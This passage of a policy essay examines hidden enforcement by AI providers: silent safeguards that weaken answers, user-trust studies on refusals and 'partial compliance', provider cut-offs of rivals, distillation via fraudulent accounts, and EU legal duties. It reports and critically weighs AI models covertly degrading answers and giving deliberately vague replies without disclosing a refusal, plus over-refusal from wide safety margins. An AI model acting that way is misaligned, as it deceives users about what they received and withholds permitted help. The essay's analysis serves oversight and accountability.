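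Researchers need protection from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because they can't test a service they're locked out of. Companies could register research accounts and promise not to close them for approved tests, but tests on those accounts wouldn't show how the service treats ordinary customers. Consistency checks would work better if researchers could use ordinary accounts with harmless prompts, with a guarantee of quick human review if a classifier mistakes them for attackers. Registered accounts could be kept for tests that need dangerous prompts.

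## What hidden enforcement does to users' trust

Most users don't test an AI service as researchers do. They judge it by the answers they get and by what they hear about the company. Hidden enforcement can therefore lead them to trust answers they shouldn't, or to doubt answers that the company hasn't weakened.

People use "trust" for several attitudes. A user can be satisfied with one answer. She can believe the service is fair, which includes expecting the company to tell her when it restricts her. She can also have good grounds for acting on what the model writes (justified reliance).

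A developer who unknowingly gets a weakened test of her server may be satisfied with it and think the company is fair, even though she has no good reason to rely on the test.

### Refusals that people don't notice

Satisfaction is the easiest of these attitudes to measure, because researchers can simply ask. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot responses, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. They compared a full answer with four ways of holding back:

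- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offers something safer
- "partial compliance", a deliberately vague or incomplete answer with no statement that the model is refusing

Each participant tried four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They saw two questions on each, one with a harmless purpose and one with a harmful one. For example, one question was how organisations commonly prevent network intrusions, and the participant had to imagine being either an IT specialist protecting a company or an attacker looking for a way in. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. Half were full answers, and each participant saw each kind of refusal once.

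The table gives average scores from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

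A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, or 59% less. Partial compliance also raised frustration 61% less than a flat refusal did. Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency score by about 1.5 points but its satisfaction score by only 0.8. People can appreciate an explanation and still be unhappy that they didn't get what they asked for.

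The transparency scores are the most surprising result. Participants rated how transparent each response seemed about what the chatbot had decided to disclose, and gave the vague answer 4.41 and the refusal with a reason 4.25. The gap is too small to mean much, but if participants had realised that the chatbot was withholding something in the vague answer, they would presumably have rated it well below the refusal.

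Transparency ratings also depended on the participant's assigned purpose. Participants with a harmless purpose rated the vague answer about 0.55 points higher than the explained refusal, but those with a harmful purpose rated it about 0.22 points lower. General information may have been enough for most of the harmless purposes, while the harmful ones required the missing details. If so, participants with harmless purposes were less likely to notice the restriction.

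Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which has some advantages. People often turn down awkward requests indirectly to be polite, and a general answer can be useful without helping an attacker. It also spares an innocent user a lecture. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it creates "an illusion of compliance", and people may like an unannounced refusal only while they don't know that it is one. Participants rated each answer right after reading it and didn't rate it again after learning that some answers were vague on purpose, so the study can't show whether they would still have preferred those answers.

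A company might keep much of the benefit by giving the same general answer and adding that it had left out the specifics. The study didn't test this. The closest response it tested was the refusal with an alternative, which mostly pointed people towards a safer topic instead of answering their question in general terms.

The study by Zheng and colleagues has other limits that matter for hidden enforcement. Each test was a single question and answer, but a real developer would ask a follow-up question and might then notice the model kept avoiding details. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles, and all the participants lived in the United States. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the ratings don't reflect the consequences of relying on a bad one.

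AI models rarely used this style in tests. Zheng and colleagues found it less often than other kinds of refusal in nine models, and found that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. Li and colleagues classified 4% of responses as partial compliance, although their definition required the model to deliver a recognisable part of the task. But a company that trained its models mainly on user satisfaction could easily end up with models that use this style more often.

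### When reasons help

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. In the study, 599 US adults saw AI responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and the rest were an equal mix of true and false answers. Some groups read only that the AI was unable to answer, while others also read that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

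When two responses were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A reason seems to make an occasional refusal more tolerable, but it can't make up for repeated ones. That is a problem for safeguards with wide safety margins, such as those on Claude Fable 5 at launch, because the people they interrupt most may benefit least from better refusal messages.

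Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Users could also prefer a weakened answer to a refusal, even when they would have been better off with no answer. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a company should replace refusals with something less conspicuous.

Overall opinions of the system hardly changed, however. Nahar and colleagues combined 13 ratings, including how trustworthy, reliable and competent the AI seemed, and found no significant difference between the groups. Participants rated a system that refused 22% of the questions about as highly as one that never refused. Companies may therefore have less to fear from open refusals than complaints about individual refusals suggest. But participants with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points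 higher than the systems that did refuse.

The refusals didn't make people trust the system's other answers more. Participants rated those answers no more accurate than answers from a system that always responded, so they apparently didn't see refusing as a sign of care.

Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons in this experiment to questions. The reasons didn't describe anything that had happened inside a model, yet they still raised satisfaction. A company could get the same benefit from a plausible but wrong explanation, which would leave a developer happier but no better able to fix her request. The refusals in the experiment also concerned missing knowledge. A message suggesting that the user is planning a cyberattack might affect her opinion of the company much more.

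### What social media users did with missing explanations

Research linking explanations to perceived fairness predates AI chatbots. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues published a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed. More than a third didn't understand why their posts were removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

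That doesn't prove the explanations caused the difference. Moderators who explain removals may also make better decisions or run friendlier communities. But the finding fits other evidence from Reddit that users who receive explanations break fewer rules later.

Shadowbanning, in which a platform hides or demotes someone's posts without telling them, is closer to hidden enforcement in AI. In a study published in 2018, Sarah Myers West found that users who had experienced moderation developed their own theories about how it worked and who was behind it. A user who suspects a shadowban has to guess whether the platform demoted her or her audience lost interest, and she may wrongly blame the platform or herself.

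In a 2015 experiment, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users which of their friends' posts the news feed had left out. More than half hadn't known that software was choosing posts for them, and many of these people were surprised and angry. Some had assumed that friends were deliberately hiding posts from them. Months later, most participants were about as satisfied with the feed as before, and knowing about the software had made them feel more in control.

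This suggests that disclosure can cause anger without permanently driving people away. But the Facebook users could see what they had missed, and much of it was probably unimportant. Someone who learns that an AI company may have weakened her answers usually can't see the better versions. She may also have built work on those answers, and checking that work is harder than scrolling through a friend's old posts.

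AI users guess at causes too, and they can notice a real change but misidentify it. After people complained that newer GPT models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. The researchers scored 2,100 responses and concluded that the balance between caution and engagement had changed, not the models' empathy. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, so the finding may not apply to the larger models that many subscribers were using. But it suggests why users who feel a model has become "cold" may need the company to tell them about a new safety setting.

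### Learning about hidden behaviour

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people received advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive. One group used an interface that exposed the agent's manipulative tactics. Their average rating of whether the AI had good intentions was 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the group without the interface. This was the largest difference among the study's measures of trust.

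The researchers told both groups about the incentive at the end, but the people who had seen the tactics exposed still rated the agent's advice lower than the others did. The timing of disclosure may therefore also matter, and a company that confesses late might keep more goodwill than one whose users discover the concealment while it is happening. Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups on nearly every measure, so one company's concealment could make people more suspicious of services that conceal nothing.

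The agent in the study manipulated people for its own ends, which is worse than a safeguard meant to prevent harm, so hidden enforcement could well reduce trust less. The study is still a better guide to the effects of hidden degradation than experiments with open refusals, because its participants learned that a system that seemed helpful had been working against them.

Public reactions to real cases are harder to interpret, but there are many more of them. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. People used the hashtag to oppose the removal of GPT-4o and changes to how ChatGPT handled it, including the safety routing of September 2025. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to classify, and the most common main theme was OpenAI's response and trustworthiness, at 15%.

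In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to disclose and explain its changes, respond to them or take responsibility for its decisions. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o. In 21%, they objected to interventions such as routing and safety restrictions, and only 1% of the posts included a request for compensation or another specific remedy. Even in a campaign to save a particular model, how OpenAI treated its users seems to have mattered about as much as the model.

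These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu has so far reported comparing its classifications with a human coder's only for the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, not for the themes or demands. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, so they represent a committed group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), examined 1,482 posts from the same campaign and also found complaints about losing choice and control. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A better replacement model wouldn't necessarily resolve that complaint, because it is about fairness.

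The reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard was more about whether people could rely on the model. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, many people in the AI community felt they would "never be able to trust Fable to assist with their research". Some already had doubts about Anthropic. Goldman noted that earlier in 2026, developers had complained about changes to Claude Code that the company rolled out quietly and that they thought made the tool worse. People who remembered that dispute had less reason to assume that Anthropic would warn them the next time.

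### How suspicious should a user be?

When an AI model gives a poor answer, it is usually because the question was hard or badly worded, or because the model made a mistake. Hidden degradation is another possible cause, but users had little reason to consider it until Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

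Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers are poor, and that every weakened answer is poor too. If *w* is the share of answers that the company secretly weakens, then:

chance that a poor answer was weakened = *w* ÷ [*w* + 0.05 × (1 − *w*)]

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. Out of a million answers, the safeguard would weaken 300, and about 50,000 others would be poor for ordinary reasons. The chance that the safeguard weakened any particular poor answer is therefore about 0.6%, so a typical user would be wrong to blame it.

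If 30% of an organisation's requests were affected, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimates, the same calculation gives about a 90% chance that a poor answer had been weakened. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 would be weakened and 35 of the other 700 would be poor. The table includes two cases in between.

| Share of answers weakened | Who this might describe | Chance that a poor answer was weakened |
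|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | All users on average | 0.6% |
| 0.3% | An affected laboratory with 100 times the average traffic | 6% |
| 3% | An affected laboratory with ten times the average traffic | 38% |
| 30% | An affected organisation with average traffic | 90% |

The user can't tell which row applies to her, though a novelist can reasonably assume she is near the top. An engineer who trains language models might belong in any row, or in none if the safeguard never affects her organisation. Asking for another answer wouldn't show which row applies, because the safeguard might weaken that answer too.

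The 5% is only an assumption. On difficult engineering tasks, perhaps 30% of ordinary answers are poor, and the chance in the last row would then be 59% instead of 90%. The user might notice that she was getting more poor answers than before, but that could also be because she had started working on harder problems.

Weakened answers that look good are more dangerous than obviously poor ones. Suppose the safeguard affects 30% of an organisation's requests, but only half of the weakened answers are obviously poor. Out of 1,000 answers, 150 would be weakened but look fine, and 665 would be good answers that the safeguard had not affected. About 18% of the answers that the engineer was happy with would then be weakened, so she would have to check them all before relying on any.

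Notices on every weakened answer would remove this suspicion, but only if the engineer trusted the company to provide them. She could then attribute an unmarked mistake to ordinary causes. Suppose that after Anthropic's reversal she still thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden safeguard that would weaken 30% of her requests. Each request would then have a 1.5% chance of being weakened, and when she got a poor answer, she should put the chance that it was weakened at about 23%. Even a small doubt about the company's honesty leaves considerable doubt about its answers, which may be why a quick apology didn't satisfy every critic.

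Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that AI companies should take guarantees about how a model behaves in use as seriously as their published standards for training it. The Fable 5 safeguard shows why, because it was a separate system that could change the model's behaviour after training. Even a user who had read everything Anthropic had published about Claude's intended character had no grounds for relying on a particular answer.

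### Do distrustful users leave?

People often say they would stop using a service they distrusted. In a survey of 299 US users, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people expected to trust a model less, and use it less, if it weighed conflicting information badly. The researchers set their hypotheses in advance and matched the sample to the US population by age and sex. But the survey wasn't about moderation, and it didn't track what people actually did. Someone who says she would leave may stay because the competitors are worse or because her colleagues all use the same tool.

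Evidence that users actually leave is mostly anecdotal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described the reaction in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 and some users suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and wrote, "I'm done." The upvotes show that many people sympathised, but nobody knows how many of them cancelled, or whether the poster did.

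OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would start showing which model was in use. Platformer expected the anger to fade, and argued that if a company can't give users control, it should at least be open about its choices. The quick reversal makes it harder to tell how users would have acted on distrust alone, because some angry users got what they wanted before they had to decide whether to leave.

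Only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This figure may understate how many people switched or planned to, because a campaign to keep a model attracts people who want to stay, and someone who has already moved to Claude or Gemini has little reason to keep posting. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that it had no equivalent replacement. Some users may have stayed because they felt they had no alternative, rather than because they trusted OpenAI.

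Even a count of cancellations would be hard to interpret. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit complaint about people who had cancelled because they thought OpenAI was making GPT-4o free for everyone. Other users leave over price or a better competing model. A fast-growing service can also lose many distrustful customers without its total falling. If it starts a month with a million subscribers, gains 80,000 and loses 20,000 over a hidden safeguard, it still grows by 6%.

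Anthropic has better data for studying the Fable 5 case, since it can see which customers renewed after June 2026. But customers who got weakened answers weren't told, so any who left may have been disappointed with the model rather than distrustful. To isolate the effect of distrust, Anthropic would need to check whether machine-learning companies whose answers the safeguard never affected left more often than similar customers in other fields after the news came out.

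## Enforcement against rivals and competition between providers

Anthropic aimed its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 at people building advanced AI models, some of whom work for its competitors. A similar conflict of interest arises whenever one AI company buys access to another's model. The provider writes the rules, decides whether the customer has broken them, and keeps most of the evidence. It may also gain sales if the customer loses access.

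An action against a rival can still be fair, because a competitor can be a real security risk or use far more computing power than it pays for. But a provider has an incentive to give whichever reason sounds best, so outsiders need evidence to check that reason against. The table lists what they might expect to see under each motive.

| Motive | What outsiders might expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | The provider restricts the dangerous use for every customer and still allows safe uses |
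| Cost | The restriction depends on how much the customer uses, and paying the full price lifts it |
| Commercial | The restriction depends on what the customer sells or who owns it |

Motives can overlap, and some actions fit more than one row.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", as The American Bazaar (2025) quoted them. The terms also forbid reverse engineering. The phrase "product or service" covers many kinds of business, because Claude can write code, draft documents and search the web. A customer could become a competitor without changing anything if Anthropic launched a product in the customer's field.

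Abraham and Bucknall found broad bans on competing use at OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI too, so a company that trains models can't easily avoid the rule by changing provider. These bans restrict distillation that would produce a competing model, though Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" because AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

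Some terms also restrict which software customers may use. According to Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary*, customers may use logins from Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai. Google has a similar rule for its coding tool Antigravity. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google's published guidance now names Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as tools that people may not use with an Antigravity login.

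Access can also depend on a customer's location and ownership. In February 2026, Anthropic said that, for national security reasons, it did not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access because of its parent company, whatever it used Claude for. OpenAI and Google also publish lists of the countries where they offer their models.

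### Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

In early June 2025, Anthropic stopped supplying Claude models directly to Windsurf, a programming tool. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that it did so mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf (the purchase later fell through). He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

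Outsiders could partly test the shortage explanation. The American Bazaar (2025) noted that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. A general shortage would probably have affected all four coding tools. Windsurf's users could also still reach Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API keys, and those requests would have used Anthropic's computing power too. Competition with Claude Code doesn't fully explain the decision either, since Cursor also competed with it. The evidence suggests that the reason was Windsurf's expected change of owner. Kaplan also gave this reason, so outsiders did not have to infer it.

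Anthropic then revoked OpenAI's own API access on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, and Wired reported this three days later. Anthropic said it did this because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, which it called "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety work. OpenAI also said the decision was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

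Both accounts could be true, since a team can compare Claude's answers with its own model's and also use Claude to write code. Records of OpenAI's requests would show how much it did of each, but only the two companies have them.

The rule Anthropic enforced here is openly commercial, so outsiders don't need to look for a hidden commercial motive, but they do need to know whether Anthropic enforces the rule evenly. Engineers at many AI companies probably use Claude Code, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of those companies it has cut off. A notice saying whether OpenAI was cut off for "writing code for a competing model" or for "comparing models" would have given it a specific claim to answer. Such a notice would help a small start-up even more, because Wired is unlikely to report on its suspension.

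Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is sensible because rivals have the skill and motivation to find a model's faults. But if Anthropic alone decides what counts as benchmarking, it could refuse a comparison it expects to lose.

### Coding tools and flat-rate subscriptions

OpenClaw and OpenCode are agents that need another company's model to run. A user can pay for that model by the token through its API or try to log in with a flat-rate subscription, which is much cheaper for heavy use. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, an agent that read 5 million tokens a day would cost $1,500 a month. Google's most expensive AI subscription cost $250 a month in February 2026.

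Anthropic's rule against using subscription logins in other tools dates from February 2024, but Engineer's Codex wrote that it "went unenforced until the economics forced action". After Anthropic made the rule explicit in early 2026, OpenCode removed support for Claude subscriptions and cited "anthropic legal requests". According to HEAL Security (2026), Anthropic banned the practice because people were using cheap subscriptions to avoid higher API prices, and because the unusual traffic made faults harder to diagnose.

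The cost explanation is credible. Anthropic had also limited its own tool, Claude Code, in 2025, after saying that some people were running it around the clock, according to VentureBeat. But a cap on total use would control costs whichever tool people chose. A ban on outside tools also affects light users, and it steers everyone towards Claude Code. The motive is harder to judge because the rule went unenforced for two years, and a company that leaves a rule unenforced can later choose when to enforce it and against whom.

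Google acted more abruptly when it disabled Antigravity accounts in February 2026. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity and was previously Windsurf's chief executive, blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had slowed the service for others. He acknowledged that some of the blocked users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. According to PiunikaWeb, he also said that in many cases more than 90% of an account's activity came from outside tools.

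The dates don't fit very well with the theory that Google's bans were aimed at OpenAI. VentureBeat found the timing "particularly pointed" because the bans cut OpenClaw off from Google's models, and OpenAI had announced on 15 February that it was hiring the tool's creator, Peter Steinberger. But Vadim had already sent his appeal on 11 February, so at least one ban came before the announcement. Google also prohibited OpenCode, and it told people who wanted to use outside tools to switch to an API key. A company trying mainly to shut out a rival's product would have less reason to offer that option.

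However, a subscriber to Google's most expensive plan wrote in the same forum thread that he had used only a few tokens before his ban. If that is true, Google was punishing the choice of tool even when the load was small. Google could settle the question by publishing how much the banned accounts had used.

Another user asked in *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users* (2026) why Google had no list of permitted tools before it began banning people. Google named three prohibited tools soon afterwards. It could have named them a month earlier without revealing how it detected them, and many of the bans might have been unnecessary.

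### Large-scale distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report.

The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It linked them to the companies through IP addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so readers have to trust Anthropic's attribution.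 An independent auditor could check it without publishing the detection methods.

Anthropic gave both safety and competitive reasons. It argued that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign governments could use them for cyberattacks and surveillance. It also objected that competitors could acquire its capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost".

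Anthropic's terms ban distillation by competitors, with no exception for those that have strong safeguards of their own, which suggests that the company wants to protect its investment as well as safety. But the case for enforcement here doesn't depend on the motive, because a customer who opens thousands of accounts under false identities has broken a rule that any online service might have.

Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". If those safeguards alter answers without notice, they are another form of hidden degradation. A company that uses one prompt to sort 50,000 product reviews sends many repetitive requests, as a distiller does. If Anthropic mistook it for one, the company might never find out why its results got worse.

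### OpenAI and Cursor in 2026

OpenAI gave far more notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later, and would not supply its next model, Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave specific reasons. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It added that those terms were similar to xAI's own. It also explained the timing by saying that the contract allowed cancellation only for a limited period after a change of owner.

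In early December, OpenAI reversed its decision and made a new deal that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). The past violations hadn't changed, so something else must have changed. OpenAI may have won stronger guarantees, such as a right to inspect how SpaceX uses the models, or it may have received a better price. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing any new safeguards, even if it kept the price private. Outsiders can ask this question only because OpenAI had put its original reasons in writing.

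鲍 reports in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown responded to the planned cut-off by promising more computing power for Claude models in Cursor. A rival had just bought Cursor, yet a year earlier Anthropic had refused to supply a coding tool that a rival was only expected to buy. Anthropic already had a partnership with SpaceX, which provides it with computing capacity, so its willingness to serve a competitor seems to depend partly on what else the two companies trade.

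### Does openness win customers?

Direct evidence is scarce. The clearest comparison comes from Steinberger, whom Business Today (2026) quoted as complaining, "Even Anthropic pings me and is nice about issues. Google just... bans?" He said OpenClaw would drop its support for Google. His comparison suggests that a company can restrict an outside developer and keep some goodwill if it contacts the developer first. But Steinberger is only one developer, and he had just joined one of Google's main competitors.

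Openness may also lose a company customers at first. Suppose a buyer tries two services for a week, and both restrict 3% of her requests. The first shows a notice each time, while the second gives her a weaker answer without telling her. The first service looks more restrictive, so she may well choose the second. Openness becomes an advantage only if buyers learn that the second service hides its restrictions, usually from a leak, a log file or the company's own disclosure. This argument rests on a hypothetical case rather than data, but it helps explain why competition alone may not make companies more open.

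A company might also worry that abusers will choose whichever provider explains its moderation decisions most fully. Those running the distillation campaigns seem to care more about what a model can do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a spammer can use almost any model, so they might prefer the provider whose limits are easiest to learn.

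AI companies can make switching providers less useful to abusers by sharing what they know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation attempts through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But one company's false positive could make its competitors suspect the same innocent customer, who might then lose access to several providers without learning which company first flagged them. Bloomberg doesn't report any case of this.

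Companies could measure the trade-off for minor offences. Suppose clearer notices kept 200 more customers, each paying $240 a year, but attracted 50 more spammers. The customers would bring in $48,000 a year, so clearer notices would lose money only if the average spammer cost the company more than $960 a year. This calculation doesn't work for rules against biological weapons, because a single successful evasion could be catastrophic. That is a reason to decide rule by rule how much to explain.

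### Open models and second suppliers

Suspending an account can't stop a customer from using a model that runs on their own computers. In June 2026, David Friedberg, founder of the agricultural company Ohalo, said on a podcast that his researchers had lost access to Fable for legitimate gene-editing work. He considered Chinese open models better than American ones and said the restrictions were pushing companies to change, according to The Monexus (2026).

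This anecdote is weak evidence about secrecy. The Monexus linked the lost access to silent downgrades, but Fable's biology safeguard showed users a notice. A clear explanation might not have kept Ohalo as a customer, because its researchers still couldn't have done the work. The anecdote does suggest that the limits can backfire. Anthropic restricts its models partly to keep dangerous capabilities away from Chinese developers, yet some of its customers may respond by adopting those developers' models.

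VentureBeat reported that some users also said they would stop using Google's models after the Antigravity bans, and it advised businesses to favour agent software that can run on their own systems. Neither the users' statements nor the advice shows how many people switched. The cost of hardware and maintenance could keep people from switching to open models, as could these models' often weaker performance on difficult tasks.

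Keeping a second supplier is easier, and it worked well for Cursor. When OpenAI announced the cut-off, its models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Cursor already offered Claude and Grok. The cut-off would have seriously harmed a tool that sent most of its traffic to OpenAI.

Whether a backup AI provider is worth paying for depends on the risk of a sudden ban. Suppose a business loses $5,000 for every day its AI product is offline and needs 20 days to move to a new provider. A sudden ban would cost it $100,000, so a backup connection that costs $4,000 a year is worth the money if the yearly chance of a ban is above 4%. With the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor, the business could move before losing access and might not need the backup.

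When providers don't explain their bans, a business that hears about other companies' suspensions can't tell whether its own risk is 0.1% or 10%. Cautious businesses will pay for a backup supplier they may not need, while others will go without one they should have had. But a second supplier offers limited protection to a company that builds AI models, because that supplier probably also bans customers from using its service to compete with it.

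### Antitrust and the right to choose customers

A provider accused of shutting out rivals has a strong defence, because a company can normally choose whom it serves. The US Supreme Court recognised this right in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), provided the company isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. One good reason for the rule is that a court that forced Anthropic to supply OpenAI would have to decide the price, the amount of computing power and which models to include. Another is that companies might invest less in new models if they had to share them with competitors.

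The main American exception is narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of a resort's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales without a convincing business reason.

The Windsurf and Cursor cases resemble Aspen in that a provider ended, or planned to end, an existing arrangement with a customer willing to pay. But a challenger would have to show that the provider had monopoly power, and the alternatives available to Cursor would make that very difficult. The provider's reasons would also matter, and a company that recorded a specific security or cost problem at the time would be in a better position than one that first gave its explanation after a lawsuit began. The right to refuse a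 customer would also be a poor defence for a provider that accepted a rival's money and secretly supplied weaker answers.

Agreements between competitors face stricter rules than one company's own choices. Sharing technical signs of fraud is different from jointly deciding which customers to refuse, but outsiders can't tell which one companies are doing without seeing what they exchange. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

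Officials have so far focused on other parts of the industry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in a report that *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) discusses. In August 2026, campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate AI companies for destroying books after using them, which the groups described as part of "a documented pattern of anticompetitive conduct", according to *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (Axios, 2026). The request didn't centre on suspended accounts.

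European rules on switching cloud providers offer little help to a company in Cursor's position. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider drops. Cursor had 76 days to prepare because its contract with OpenAI included a notice clause, which a smaller customer on standard terms may not have.

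## What the law requires and who can check

European law does little for a company that loses its AI supplier but more for a person who loses an account. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, can require a company to explain a restriction, reconsider it and take part in an outside appeal. In the United States, a banned user has little legal protection beyond her contract with the company.

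### Reasons, complaints and outside appeals

Article 17 of the DSA requires a company to send a user a statement of reasons if it closes her account, suspends all or part of its service, or hides her content because of something she posted or stored. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text, which says the statement must include the facts the company relied on, any use of automated tools, the rule it applied, why the content broke that rule, and how to contest the decision. The company must send the statement by the day the restriction begins.

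A statement like this would answer all four visibility questions. The notice Google sent to banned Antigravity users, which named no clause, would fall well short. But the company only has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", so it may be able to withhold a detection threshold. It has less room to withhold the conduct it penalized, because the user must learn enough to contest the decision effectively.

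Article 17 doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam, or when the company has no contact details for the user. Official orders to remove content have separate rules.

Article 20 also requires companies to offer a free internal complaint process for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the company can't leave it entirely to software. If the rule applied to the ChatGPT subscriber whose appeal failed within about an hour, OpenAI would have to show that staff had supervised that rejection.

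Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, the body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the company pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the company nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. But the body can't impose a binding settlement, according to the text of Article 21 on Prighter. The user can still go to court.

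### Why a private chatbot fits poorly

These duties depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to keep. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public.

| Type of service | Main duties | Clearest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Statement of reasons; reports to police about threats to life | Stored files and, arguably, conversations |
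| Online platform | The duties above, plus internal complaints and outside appeals | A public catalogue of customised chatbots |
| Very large platform or search engine | Risk assessments, yearly audits and access for researchers | ChatGPT's web search |

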